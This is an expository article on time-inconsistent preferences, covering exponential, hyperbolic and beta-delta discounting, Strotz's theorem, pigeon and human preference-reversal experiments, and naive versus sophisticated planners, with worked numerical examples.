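# Time-inconsistent preferences and self-control: hyperbolic discounting, present bias and the conflict between selves

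## Background: discounting, consistency and changes of mind

On Monday evening an office worker decides to go to the gym after work on Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes she takes a nap instead. Nothing unexpected has happened. The gym is open, and she is as tired as she is on any Tuesday. On Monday she preferred exercising on Tuesday to napping, but by Tuesday her preference has reversed. Economists call preferences time-inconsistent when they change like this merely because time has passed.

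The office worker's decision is an example of intertemporal choice, the term Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use for decisions that trade off costs and benefits occurring at different times. Other examples are saving, studying, dieting and government spending on schools or energy. People have long observed that such decisions are hard. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, trace this observation to an ancient Egyptian book of maxims that recommends self-restraint, and to Plato, whose Socrates likened the soul to a charioteer with one noble horse and one unruly one. The formal theory is much younger. It began with a model in which the office worker's change of mind cannot occur, and in much of the later work researchers debate how that model fails and what should replace it.

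### The discounted utility model

A discount function gives the weight a person now attaches to a benefit or cost, according to how far off it is. If a pleasure worth 10 units counts for only 8 when it is a day away, the weight at a delay of one day is 0.8. Discounting is exponential when each further unit of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion, so that 0.8 after one day becomes 0.64 after two and 0.512 after three. With δ for the daily factor and u for the satisfaction of each day, the value today of a whole stream of satisfactions is

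U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

and the person picks the stream with the largest total. This is the discounted utility model. Ericson and Laibson credit it to Frank Ramsey (1928) and Paul Samuelson (1937), and describe it as the working model of intertemporal choice for much of the twentieth century. It has few parameters and economists can carry it from one subject to another. It also yields a single standard of welfare, because the person's ranking of the options for a given date never depends on when one asks.

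The person in this model discounts satisfaction rather than money, a distinction Ramsey already insisted on. Anyone who can borrow and lend at an interest rate r can turn £1 now into £(1 + r) next year and back again, so he must be indifferent between the two, however impatient he is for satisfaction. Even where markets do not interfere, a discount rate is hard to infer from choices. Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that the same rankings of dated rewards fit many discount rates, provided that each rate has its own utility function.

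*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) recounts how Samuelson reached the formula while trying to measure utility. He wanted a measure that would show how much better one basket of goods was than another, not just which was better. His idea was to give a person a sum of money, let him spend it over a period while the remainder earned interest, and infer from his spending over time how much satisfaction each level of spending gave him. Samuelson had to know how the person discounted to make this inference, so he assumed a constant rate "for simplicity".

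He thought the result was poor psychology. He wrote that it was "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a sum of this form, which requires, among other things, that satisfaction at any moment depend only on consumption at that moment. But he also noticed that his spender would keep to the plan, making the same decisions even when discounting afresh from each new date instead of from the start of the period. Fievet reads this as an early recognition that exponential discounting protects a person from inconsistency over time.

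### Strotz's theorem

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked what happens when discounting is not exponential. He imagined a person who plans how best to spread a fixed stock of consumption over a period and may reconsider the plan later. He found that the person will generally abandon the plan, even if tastes and means turn out exactly as expected, because the weight given to each date depends on its distance from the present, which changes as time passes. The person's new discount function is, in Strotz's words, "the old one shifted forward in time".

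An example with two dates is enough to show why. Suppose that exercising on Tuesday takes 6 units of effort from the office worker that day and brings her 8 units of well-being on Wednesday, and that the nap has a value of zero. The table gives the value of Tuesday's exercise, as judged on each day, for four ways of discounting.

| Weights at delays of 0, 1 and 2 days | Judged on Monday | Judged on Tuesday | Outcome |
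|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.45 | 0.45 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 = +0.6 | 0.5 × 8 − 6 = −2 | Plans to exercise, naps |
| 1, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5 × 8 − 0.9 × 6 = −1.4 | 0.9 × 8 − 6 = +1.2 | Plans to nap, exercises |
| 1, 0.8, 0.64 (exponential) | 0.64 × 8 − 0.8 × 6 = +0.32 | 0.8 × 8 − 6 = +0.4 | Plans to exercise, exercises |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 (exponential) | 0.25 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 | 0.5 × 8 − 6 = −2 | Plans to nap, naps |

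Exercise is worth the effort when Wednesday's weight divided by Tuesday's is above 6/8, or 0.75. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.45, this ratio is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 as seen from Monday but 0.5/1 = 0.5 as seen from Tuesday, so the plan seems worthwhile on Monday but no longer does on Tuesday.

The ratio must be the same from both days to rule out such a crossing for all costs and benefits. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights at one and two days, then w₂/w₁ = w₁/1, or w₂ = w₁². By the same reasoning, a plan made one day earlier gives w₃ = w₁³, and so on for every delay. The weights must therefore be powers of a single number, which is exponential discounting. Strotz proved this in continuous time, where the weight must fall at a constant proportional rate, and called it the harmony case. In his example, someone who in 1956 divides consumption between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the division in 1957 if the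 relative importance of the two years has stayed the same.

The theorem gives the condition under which plans are sure to survive, but many plans also survive under other weights. With the weights in the first row, the office worker reverses herself only when the benefit of exercise lies between about 6.7 and 12 units, so she would have gone to the gym if it had been 14 units instead of 8. Not all reversals are towards indulgence, as the second row of the table shows. Strotz remarked that if the weights at first rose with delay, the result would be a kind of miser who keeps saving for an expenditure but forever postpones it.

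The theorem also applies only to weights that depend on delay. Strotz gave the example of drinking champagne on September 26. He might value it in proportion to how near the day is, or he might value it because September 26 is his birthday. Only the nearness changes as the day approaches, so valuing the date itself gives him no reason to change his plans.

The mathematics does not give people a reason to discount exponentially, and Strotz doubted that most people naturally do. He was also unwilling to call those who don't irrational. He argued that sticking to a plan only because it once looked best is not a sign of rationality if it no longer looks best. But he did expect a rational person to foresee the conflict between their current plan and their later preferences, and to take it into account.

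### Impatience, stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

A person is impatient if she would rather have a good thing sooner than later. The last row of the table describes someone extremely impatient, who halves the weight of everything with each day's delay. She never plans to exercise and never does. She may save nothing and ruin her health, but her preferences are time-consistent because she keeps to her plans. Strotz reported a related point from a colleague, S. A. Thore, that a spendthrift who keeps abandoning his plans may still behave more conservatively than a consistent planner with a higher constant discount rate. How much people save or exercise therefore doesn't show whether their preferences are consistent.

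Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency all require a ranking to stay the same when dates change. They differ in which dates change, and *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) defines each separately. A choice between $100 and a slightly larger sum a week later illustrates the difference.

| Property | Two questions that must get the same answer |
|---|---|
| Stationarity | Asked today: $100 today or $110 in a week? Asked today: $100 in four weeks or $110 in five? |
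| Time invariance | Asked today: $100 today or $110 in a week? Asked in four weeks: $100 at once or $110 a week later? |
| Time consistency | Asked today: $100 in four weeks or $110 in five? Asked in four weeks: $100 at once or $110 a week later? |

Stationarity means that adding the same delay to both options doesn't change which one a person prefers. Time invariance means that the value a person places on a reward depends on how far away it is when they are asked, not on the calendar date. Time consistency means that a person's preference between two payments on fixed dates stays the same whenever they are asked.

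The table contains only three different questions, and each appears twice. If any two rows hold, all three questions get the same answer, so the third row holds too. Halevy proves that, for all amounts and dates, any two of the properties imply the third. No single property implies another, though, and it is easy to think of people who have only one.

The office worker with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.45 discounts in the same way every day, so her preferences are time-invariant, but they are neither stationary nor consistent. Someone with a bill due tonight may take $100 today over $110 next week, prefer the $110 when both payments are a month further off, and still prefer it when the month is up. His preferences are consistent, but neither stationary nor time-invariant. A third person discounts exponentially, at a low rate today and a high rate next month. Her preferences are stationary on each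 date, but she doesn't keep to her plans, even though she has no present bias.

The distinction matters for interpreting experiments. Many ask people only today's two questions, and find that they take the earlier payment when it is immediate but wait for the later one when both are distant. Halevy points out that these answers are not inconsistent. They predict broken plans only if the person's preferences are also time-invariant, which most of the literature has assumed. He asked students all three kinds of question. Millner (2018) similarly criticizes researchers who assume invariance when studying collective decisions, because they overlook the possibility that a group can choose consistently over time without having time-invariant preferences.

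Wolfgang Schwarz's 2017 essay *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that time invariance is a less harmless assumption than it seems, because it can fail even when tastes do not change. In its example, someone enjoys a glass of wine now and then but not every day. She had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and knows that she will have some in nine days. She prefers wine today to no wine today, and no wine in ten days to wine in ten days. When the tenth day comes, she still wants none. Stationarity and time invariance both fail, although her tastes have not changed and she agrees with her earlier self.

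Schwarz thinks the problem is that Halevy's framework tacitly assumes the value of each day's consumption does not depend on what comes before and after. Samuelson had listed much the same assumption among the weak points of his own model. Halevy states that he imposes no such restriction, and his proof works without it, since it only substitutes one ranking for another. The wine drinker is a problem for how violations of time invariance are interpreted. When a person's answers violate it, her tastes may have changed, or her circumstances may differ between the two dates.

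### Inconsistent choices and inconsistent preferences

If the office worker had twisted her ankle on Tuesday morning, nobody would blame her for missing her workout. Ericson and Laibson's definition of consistency allows for such cases. They call a person's preferences dynamically consistent if, for every situation that might arise on Tuesday, what she wants on Monday for that situation matches what she wants on Tuesday when she is in it. The situation includes her own condition, such as a twisted ankle, and her surroundings, such as whether anything tempting is within reach.

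On this definition, the way to test her preferences is to ask her on Monday what she would want on Tuesday after four hours' sleep, making clear that her answer does not bind her, and then see what she wants on a Tuesday after four hours' sleep. If she favours the nap both times, her preferences are consistent. She changed her choice because she had made Monday's plan for an ordinary day, so comparing that plan with Tuesday's behaviour is the wrong test. Ericson and Laibson therefore hold that a person's choices can be inconsistent over time even when her preferences are consistent, and several theories of self-control depend on this distinction.

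Choices about money can also have innocent explanations, and Halevy names two. First, cash in hand is certain, whereas a promised payment might never arrive, so a preference for $100 today may come from caution and have little to do with impatience. Second, people cannot fully foresee when they will be short of money, so someone who meant to wait for the $110 may find in four weeks that she needs the $100. News, a passing mood or a run of random shocks can also change a choice. Frederick and colleagues argue throughout their review that time preference proper is only one of many considerations that affect choices between dates.

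Strotz could ignore all this because he assumed that the people in his model meet no surprises. An economist with a year of gym records can't assume that. The records show which visits the office worker made and which she skipped, but not how she slept or what, on Monday, she would have wanted to do on a Tuesday like that one.

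## Hyperbolic discounting and the reversal of preferences

The idea that discounting is hyperbolic, meaning steep for short delays and shallow for long ones, came out of experiments with pigeons. In these experiments, researchers can control much of what gym records leave out. They can keep the birds equally hungry from day to day and give them the same choice thousands of times. Researchers later looked for the same pattern in people's choices about money.

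### From the matching law to single choices

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported that pigeons with two keys to peck divide their pecks in proportion to the food each key yields. If one key supplies two-thirds of the grain, it receives about two-thirds of the pecks. Psychologists later extended this matching law to the size and delay of each reward. Pecking is proportional to a reward's size and inversely proportional to its delay, so grain that arrives after 4 seconds attracts twice as many pecks as the same amount after 8.

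The matching law describes how animals spread their effort over many rewards. The psychiatrist George Ainslie applied it to a single choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, as he recounts in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (2012). If the value V that an animal places on a reward is proportional to the reward's size A and inversely proportional to its delay D, then V = A/D. Plotted against delay, value is a hyperbola that falls steeply at first and then flattens.

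Suppose one key gives a bird 2 seconds' access to grain, and another gives 4 seconds' access but makes the bird wait 4 seconds longer. If a reward's value is its access time divided by its delay, then when the smaller reward is 1 second away, the values are 2/1 = 2 and 4/5 = 0.8, and the bird should choose the smaller one. When the smaller reward is 8 seconds away, the values are 2/8 = 0.25 and 4/12 = 0.33, and the bird should choose the larger one.

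### What the pigeons chose

Ainslie first tested for such a change of preference indirectly, in an experiment he published in full in 1974. A pigeon could peck a key for a small amount of grain at once, or leave the key alone and get a larger amount after a delay. Most birds nearly always pecked. Ainslie then added an earlier key in a different colour. Pecking it only kept the original key from becoming available, so the bird had to wait for the larger reward. Three of the ten birds pecked the earlier key consistently. They did not peck it when the original key would become available anyway, so they were not simply attracted to the colour.

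Ainslie writes in the *Annotated Bibliography* of his own work that this result implied a temporary preference for the smaller reward without demonstrating it directly. Ainslie and Herrnstein tested for it directly in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (1981), using six pigeons and the same rewards as in the example above. A peck on the green key brought 2 seconds of grain after D seconds, and a peck on the white key brought 4 seconds of grain after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds, so a bird could not reach its next meal sooner by taking the smaller reward. They varied D between 0.01 and 12 seconds, changing it only after the birds' choices had settled. The experiment took 320 sessions over 11 months.

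With D at 0.01 seconds, all six birds preferred the smaller reward. At longer delays, all six chose the larger reward on most or all trials. The switch occurred somewhere between 0.01 and 8 seconds, consistent with the 4 seconds predicted by the formula V = A/D.

Ainslie and Herrnstein then returned D to 0.01 seconds. Four birds went back to choosing the smaller reward on almost every trial, but the other two kept choosing the larger one every time. One of these two had gone through the delays in ascending order and the other in descending order, so order alone does not explain why they persisted. They may have learned to wait or just kept up a habit.

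### Mazur's formula

The formula V = A/D cannot be right for very short delays, because it gives any immediate reward an infinite value. The psychologist James Mazur proposed a version in 1987 that avoids the problem:

V = A/(1 + kD)

An immediate reward has the value A. The constant k measures how steeply the animal discounts, and 1/k is the delay at which a reward has lost half its value.

Mazur looked for pairs of delays that made pigeons indifferent between a smaller and a larger reward. One key gave 2 seconds of grain after a fixed delay. The other gave 6 seconds of grain after a delay that Mazur adjusted in response to the bird's choices, until the bird chose both keys equally often. He repeated this with other fixed delays.

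The procedure separates the two theories because they predict different increases in how long a bird will wait for the larger reward when the smaller one is also delayed further. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, a simulation study that uses Mazur's method, gives the rule for each. Under exponential discounting, each extra second of delay to the smaller reward increases the wait the bird will accept for the larger one by exactly one second. Under Mazur's formula, the increase is three seconds, because the larger reward is three times the size.

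For example, a bird with k = 1 per second is indifferent between 2 seconds of grain immediately and 6 seconds of grain after a 2-second wait. If the smaller reward is delayed by 10 seconds, this bird will wait up to 32 seconds for the larger one. An exponential discounter with the same initial indifference would wait only 12 seconds. The hyperbola fitted the choices of Mazur's pigeons better than the exponential curve did, and later researchers found that it also describes the choices of rats, mice and rhesus monkeys well.

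### Where the curves cross

Mazur's formula gives the time at which a preference will reverse. The table shows this for a person with k = 1 per day who can choose between $100 on one date and $110 a day later.

| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 | $110 |
| 10 | 100/11 = 9.09 | 110/12 = 9.17 | $110 |
| 9 | 100/10 = 10 | 110/11 = 10 | Neither |
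| 8 | 100/9 = 11.11 | 110/10 = 11 | $100 |
| 0 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | $100 |

Both values rise as the dates approach, but the value of the $100 rises faster near the end and overtakes the other when the payment is 9 days off. In general, for a smaller reward S and a larger reward L that comes g days later, the switch falls where the smaller reward is

gS/(L − S) − 1/k

days away. If this number is negative, no reversal occurs, and the person waits for the larger reward even when the smaller one is available at once. For $100 and $110 a day apart, that is the case for anyone whose k is below 0.1 per day. The same expression also sets an upper limit. However steeply someone discounts, the switch between these two payments must come within the last 10 days.

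A k of 1 per day makes the arithmetic easy, but it is unrealistically steep for money. A person who discounted like that would take $4 today over $100 in a month.

Exponential curves cannot cross in this way. If each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by δ, then the value of the later reward divided by the value of the sooner one is

Lδ^(D+g) / Sδ^D = (L/S)δ^g

and D has dropped out. With δ = 0.9, the $110 is worth 0.99 times as much as the $100 whether the payments are a month away or the first is due today, so the person always prefers the $100. The argument does assume that the person discounts both rewards at the same rate, and for people that assumption turns out to be doubtful.

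### Answers about money

The economist Ariel Rubinstein, in *Economics and Psychology*, calls the connection between findings on pigeons and human behaviour "rather tenuous", since few people believe that an animal understands its choice as a person would. The delays also differ by a factor of about a million, from a few seconds for pigeons to a few months for people. Rubinstein thinks the main justification for hyperbolic discounting comes from the experiments on people.

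The economist Richard Thaler ran one of the earliest such studies in 1981. He asked people how much money they would need to receive after various delays for it to be as attractive as $15 now. Frederick and colleagues report the median answers and calculate the continuously compounded yearly discount rates they imply.

| Delay | Median answer | Average rate from today | Rate since the previous date |
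|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20 | 345% | 345% |
| 1 year | $50 | 120% | 100% |
| 10 years | $100 | 19% | 7.7% |

An exponential discounter who valued money in proportion to its amount would have the same discount rate in every row. Several other groups found a similar decline in the rate, and researchers found that a hyperbola fitted such answers better than an exponential.

Thaler's discount rates also fall faster than Mazur's formula allows. Someone who wants $20 in a month instead of $15 now has a k of 4 per year, and by the formula should ask for $75 after a year and $615 after ten. Formulas with a second parameter, such as the one George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 1992, can come much closer to respondents' actual answers.

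A steep decline over months also does not guarantee a reversal over days. A k of 4 per year is about 0.011 per day, well below the 0.1 needed for the preference between $100 and $110 to reverse. According to the formula, Thaler's typical respondent would wait a day for the extra $10 even if the $100 were available immediately.

Frederick and colleagues looked for the same decline across studies by plotting each study's estimated discount rate against its average delay. Studies with longer delays gave lower rates, but the correlation almost disappeared when they left out studies with delays of a year or less. Under hyperbolic discounting, the rate would keep falling after the first year. The pattern fits the beta-delta model at least as well, since in that model people give extra weight to the present and discount everything later at a steady rate.

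In a few cases the discount rate rises with delay. Frederick asked 228 people to imagine a job with pleasant and unpleasant days, and to say how many extra pleasant days in a future year would be as attractive as 20 extra this year. The average answer was 21 for next year and 40 for five years ahead, which implies an annual rate of 5 percent over one year and 15 percent over five. Frederick and colleagues suggest that comparing two successive years makes people want things to improve from one to the next.

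### Reversals in people

Falling rates are to be expected if people reverse their preferences, but several experiments looked for the reversals themselves. In 1983 Ainslie and Varda Haendel found them in people with and without a substance abuse disorder, and according to Ainslie it made no difference whether the money was real. A substantial number of people said they would take $50 at once over $100 in six months, but not $50 in three months over $100 in nine. Some still preferred the $50 when it was three months away, but switched to the $100 when the payments were 12 and 18 months away. The pull of an immediate reward cannot explain this switch, because neither choice included an immediate payment. Mazur's formula predicts it, because under the formula the switch between these two payments must come when the $50 is less than six months away.

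Leonard Green, Nathanael Fristoe and Joel Myerson found similar reversals in 1994. The textbook chapter *Exponential discounting anomalies* illustrates this with one of their choices, between $20 now and $50 in three months. People who took the $20 switched to the $50 when both payments were further off. In later experiments, Green, Myerson and Macaux found that people discounted less as the delay to the sooner payment grew (*Temporal discounting when the choice is between two delayed rewards*).

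Kris Kirby and Herrnstein found the most consistent reversals in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995). They asked 36 people to choose between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, and varied the delays. As the delays to both rewards got shorter, 34 of the 36 switched from the larger reward to the smaller one.

In the largest survey, *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues asked 13,629 people in 61 countries about sums in local currency. They found departures from the discounted utility model at consistent rates across the sample, and people with low incomes did not differ significantly from the rest. The survey makes it unlikely that the earlier results were peculiar to American students, but it provides little evidence about whether people's answers would change with time.

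### The magnitude effect

Thaler also varied the size of the payments. On average, people were indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, between $250 now and $350 in a year, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year. The implied annual discount rates are 139, 34 and 29 percent. Most studies that vary the amount find this magnitude effect, in which people discount large sums at a lower rate than small ones.

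Exponential discount curves can also cross if the smaller reward is discounted at a higher rate, so a reversal of preference does not by itself show that a person discounts hyperbolically. Suppose that each month of delay multiplies the value of $20 by 0.6 and the value of $50 by 0.7. A person would then prefer $20 now to $50 in three months, which is worth about $17 to her now. If both rewards were delayed by two more months, she would prefer the $50, because it would be worth about $8.40 and the $20 would be worth $7.20.

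This explanation does not apply to pigeons. *Discounting of delayed food rewards in pigeons and rats* (2004) reports that a simple hyperbola described the choices of both species and that neither showed a reliable magnitude effect. If pigeons discount small and large amounts of grain at the same rate, exponential discounting cannot account for their reversals. It could still account for people's reversals, so the evidence from their choices between small and large sums needs support from the fitted curves.

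Besides size, the rate depends on whether the money is a gain or a loss, and on whether a reward is being brought forward or delayed. Thaler asked people to imagine a traffic fine that they could pay now or later, and found much lower rates than for money they would receive. In many studies, a good number of people preferred to take a loss immediately rather than later. In a 1988 experiment by Loewenstein, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay an average of $54 to have it immediately, whereas people who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year. A k estimated from one set of questions may therefore not predict what the same person does in another.

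### Answers on one day and changes of mind

Thaler's questions all compared a payment today with a later one. Because nobody chose between two future payments, his results could not show a reversal of preferences. Frederick and colleagues calculated the 100 percent discount rate between one month and one year from two separate answers. Predicting a reversal from Thaler's results requires assuming that people would have used the same rate if he had asked them about that interval directly. That assumption is questionable because people seem to discount more in total when a researcher divides a period into parts.

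Kirby and Herrnstein did not need this assumption because they offered pairs of delayed rewards. They concluded that people violate stationarity. Given Halevy's distinctions, however, such answers predict abandoned plans only if people's preferences are also time-invariant.

An experimenter who wants to observe a reversal directly has to bring people back when the sooner payment is due and offer the choice again. Someone who preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 on day 30, has reversed his preference, whatever his discount function. An unexpected bill might explain one such switch. Among many participants, however, chance events should also move some people towards the later payment, so a strong shift towards the sooner one would be hard to explain by chance.

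Like the studies of people, the 1981 pigeon experiment did not give its subjects a chance to choose the larger reward in advance and then reconsider. Each bird chose once per trial, and Ainslie and Herrnstein compared its choices across conditions that were often months apart. The 1974 experiment came closer to showing a reversal, because an early key allowed a bird to act on its preference before the temptation arrived. Three birds used the key to prevent a peck that most birds almost always made when they could. Frederick and colleagues point out that people who want to restrict their own later choices would provide similar evidence, if they do so because they expect their preferences to reverse.

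## Present bias, and whether people foresee it

Economists mostly study whether people expect their own preferences to reverse using a simpler discount function than Mazur's hyperbola. It has separate parameters for present bias and ordinary impatience, so economists can model people who are right or wrong about their own present bias.

### The beta-delta model

Present bias is extra weight on the present relative to every future date. The beta-delta model, also called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, adds it to the exponential formula as a single factor β:

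U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The factor δ still compounds with each period of delay. The factor β, which lies between 0 and 1, multiplies everything in the future just once, however far off it is. If β is 1, the formula is ordinary exponential discounting. Ericson and Laibson write that economists who fit the model typically put β well below 1 and δ close to 1.

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used this formula in 1968 to describe generations. In their model, u₀ is the satisfaction of the people now alive and u₁ is that of the next generation, so a β below 1 means each generation favours itself over all its descendants. David Laibson applied the formula to one person at successive dates in a 1994 dissertation and a 1997 article. It suits both cases because a person cannot dictate today what she will do next year, just as one generation cannot dictate how much the next will save. O'Donoghue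 and Rabin coined the term "present-biased preferences" in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999).

Suppose that exercise requires 6 units of effort from the office worker now and gives her 8 units of well-being later, and that she has β = 0.7 and δ = 1. Today the benefit counts for 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, which is less than 6, so she naps. When she considers exercising tomorrow, the effort is also in the future and counts for only 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, which is less than 5.6, so she plans to go. When tomorrow comes, she again compares 5.6 with 6 and naps.

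With δ = 1, she reverses herself whenever the benefit b and the cost c satisfy b > c > βb. For an effort of 6, she does so at any benefit between 6 and about 8.6. The result depends on when she feels each effect. Ericson and Laibson point out that, in the same model, someone who greatly enjoys the physical sensation of exercise would exercise too much.

Even a modest bias can reverse a choice if the options are close. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine offering people seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. They expect that virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most would put the work off. They appeal to the reader's experience rather than to an experiment. By the formula, any β below 7/8 is enough to cause the delay.

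### One drop instead of a gradual decline

Under Mazur's formula, the discount rate keeps falling as the delay grows, while in the beta-delta model it falls only once, after the first period. Delaying a reward from now to the next period multiplies its weight by βδ, and each further period of delay multiplies it by δ. When two rewards both lie in the future, β multiplies both and cancels out, so a person's preference between them can change only when the sooner one becomes immediately available.

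Some of the people Ainslie and Haendel questioned do not fit this pattern, because they reversed their preference between payments that were all at least three months away. But Frederick and colleagues' comparison of studies found nearly steady discount rates beyond the first year, which is consistent with it.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, write that economists adopted the beta-delta form largely because it was easy to work with, and that many, themselves included, later came to believe that it also describes the psychology better. They concede that little direct evidence compares it with the hyperbola, since psychologists have mostly tested the hyperbola against the exponential and economists have mostly studied only beta-delta. They do cite experiments in which every payment is delayed. When such experiments find little departure from exponential discounting, they favour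 beta-delta, because the hyperbola predicts a departure even when all payments are delayed.

The formula does not specify how long the present lasts. In applied work, a period is often whatever interval the data cover. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that this can badly distort the estimates. A month's spending may result from thirty daily decisions, each slightly biased towards that day. An economist who treats the month as a single period will find enormous impatience, and will then wrongly predict how the same person would choose between something now and something in a month.

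### What a small preference for today implies

The most economical argument against exponential discounting needs only one observation. Suppose that someone cares 1 percent less about tomorrow's satisfaction than about today's. If she discounts exponentially, she must take off another 1 percent for every further day, and the weight she puts on a day one year from now is

0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.026.

Someone who discounted exponentially by 1% a day would care roughly 40 times as much about today as about the same day next year. O'Donoghue and Rabin think nobody is like that, so they conclude that anyone who discounts noticeably from one day to the next is not an exponential discounter.

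With a smaller daily discount rate, the same problem appears at longer delays. At 0.1 percent a day, the weight on next year is 0.694, which may sound reasonable. But the same factor must apply from each year to the next, so the weight after ten years is again only 0.026.

The table extends the argument to the other discount functions. All three start from a weight of 0.99 on tomorrow.

| Discount function | Weight in one year | Weight in ten years |
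|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 1 percent a day | 0.026 | practically 0 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.0101 per day | 0.21 | 0.026 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.99 and δ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The hyperbolic model does much better than the exponential one, but it still gives little weight to a day ten years away. Only the beta-delta model can describe someone who is slightly impatient about today and patient about everything else. The argument depends on the assumption that people discount noticeably overnight and that they discount satisfaction itself.

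### Naive, sophisticated and partially naive people

What someone with present bias does now depends partly on what she expects to do later. A naive person doesn't realize she will be present-biased in future, so she expects to act tomorrow as she wants today. A sophisticated person knows exactly how biased she will be. A partially naive person expects some bias but underestimates it.

Economists write β̂ for the value of β that a person expects her future selves to have. If her true β is 0.7, she is naive when β̂ = 1, sophisticated when β̂ = 0.7, and partially naive when β̂ is between the two. All three types are equally present-biased now and differ only in how present-biased they expect to be later.

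Strotz and Pollak had already described the two extremes, naivety and sophistication. Later economists tended to pick one without defending the choice, as O'Donoghue and Rabin complained in 1999. George Akerlof assumed naivety in a well-known essay on procrastination, and Laibson assumed sophistication. O'Donoghue and Rabin see elements of both in most people. Paying to restrict one's own choices requires some foresight, but some people keep predicting that they will have the willpower to quit smoking tomorrow, so their foresight must be incomplete.

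People who foresee their present bias may still act on it. Suppose that a report would take 6 units of effort tonight or 8 tomorrow night, the last chance to write it. With β = 0.7, tomorrow's effort counts tonight as 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, which is less than 6, so a naive and a sophisticated person both wait. The sophisticated person knows that the effort will feel like a full 8 tomorrow, but tonight she still prefers to put it off.

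Foresight matters when there are more than two dates. Economists treat the person at each date as a separate player, who controls only what she does on that date and cares about later dates according to her preferences at the time. A sophisticated person solves this game backwards, working out what she would do on the last date, then what she would do on the date before, knowing what would follow, and so on back to the present. A naive person assumes that her later selves will carry out the plan she likes best now.

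### Four Saturdays at the cinema

O'Donoghue and Rabin show the difference with a moviegoer whose local cinema is showing a mediocre film this Saturday, a good one next Saturday, a great one the week after, and a Johnny Depp film, the best of all, in the fourth week. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him. He must miss one of the films to write a report within the four weeks. He gives up the film immediately, while the reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever week he writes it.

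A time-consistent person, with β = 1, writes the report in week 1 and misses only the mediocre film. The table shows what someone with β = 1/2 compares each week.

| Week | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 now, or 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 in week 2: waits | 3 now, or 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 in week 2: waits |
| 2 | 5 now, or 0.5 × 8 = 4 in week 3: waits | 5 now, or 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 in week 4: writes |
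| 3 | 8 now, or 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 in week 4: waits | Would wait, since 6.5 is below 8 |
| 4 | Has to write, and misses the best film | |

The naive and the sophisticated person both wait in week 1 because they expect to write the report in week 2. Only the sophisticated person does so, because he sees in week 2 that if he waited, he would put the report off again in week 3 and miss the Depp film. The naive person believes each week that he will write the report the next, and so misses a film worth 13 to him when he could have missed one worth 3.

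In a second version there is no report. The moviegoer has a coupon for one film and cannot afford another, so using it brings an immediate reward. A time-consistent person waits for the Depp film.

| Week | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 now, or 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 in week 4: waits | 3 now, or 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 in week 2: goes |
| 2 | 5 now, or 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 in week 4: waits | Would go, since 0.5 × 8 = 4 is below 5 |
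| 3 | 8 now, or 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 in week 4: goes | Would go, since 6.5 is below 8 |

Awareness now leaves the sophisticated person worse off than the naive one. He knows that he would give in during week 3, so in week 2 he could expect nothing better than the great film by waiting, and he would give in then too. He foresees this, so he uses the coupon on the mediocre film. The naive person waits through the first two weeks because he wrongly expects to hold out for the best film, and he ends up seeing the great one.

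O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when a person must do something exactly once, a sophisticated person never does it later than a naive one with the same β. Sophistication therefore helps with unpleasant tasks, which people with present bias tend to do too late, but often hurts with pleasures, which they tend to take too early.

A sophisticated person can even do an unpleasant task sooner than someone with no bias at all. In another of their examples, a paper is worth 12 if a person writes it on Friday night and 18 if he writes it on Saturday or Sunday. The sports broadcasts he would miss are worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Saturday is best, with a net value of 10. But with β = 1/2, he would put the paper off on Saturday, because 18/2 − 8 = 1 is less than (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5. He foresees this on Friday, so he compares writing now, for 12/2 − 3 = 3, with writing on Sunday, for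 2.5. He therefore writes on Friday, which would look unusually diligent to an observer, and produces a worse paper.

Awareness does not always hurt when pleasures are at stake, either. Suppose films worth 6, 11 and 21 are showing over three weeks, and the moviegoer again has β = 1/2. With one coupon, the sophisticated person uses it in week 1. With two coupons and at most one film a week, he waits. If he used a coupon in week 1, he would use the other in week 2 and miss the best film. If he skips week 1, he can use both coupons only by going in weeks 2 and 3, so he sees films worth 32 in total. The naive person goes in week 1, meaning to save his second coupon for week 3, but then uses it in week 2 and gets only 17.

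### How costly naive planning can become

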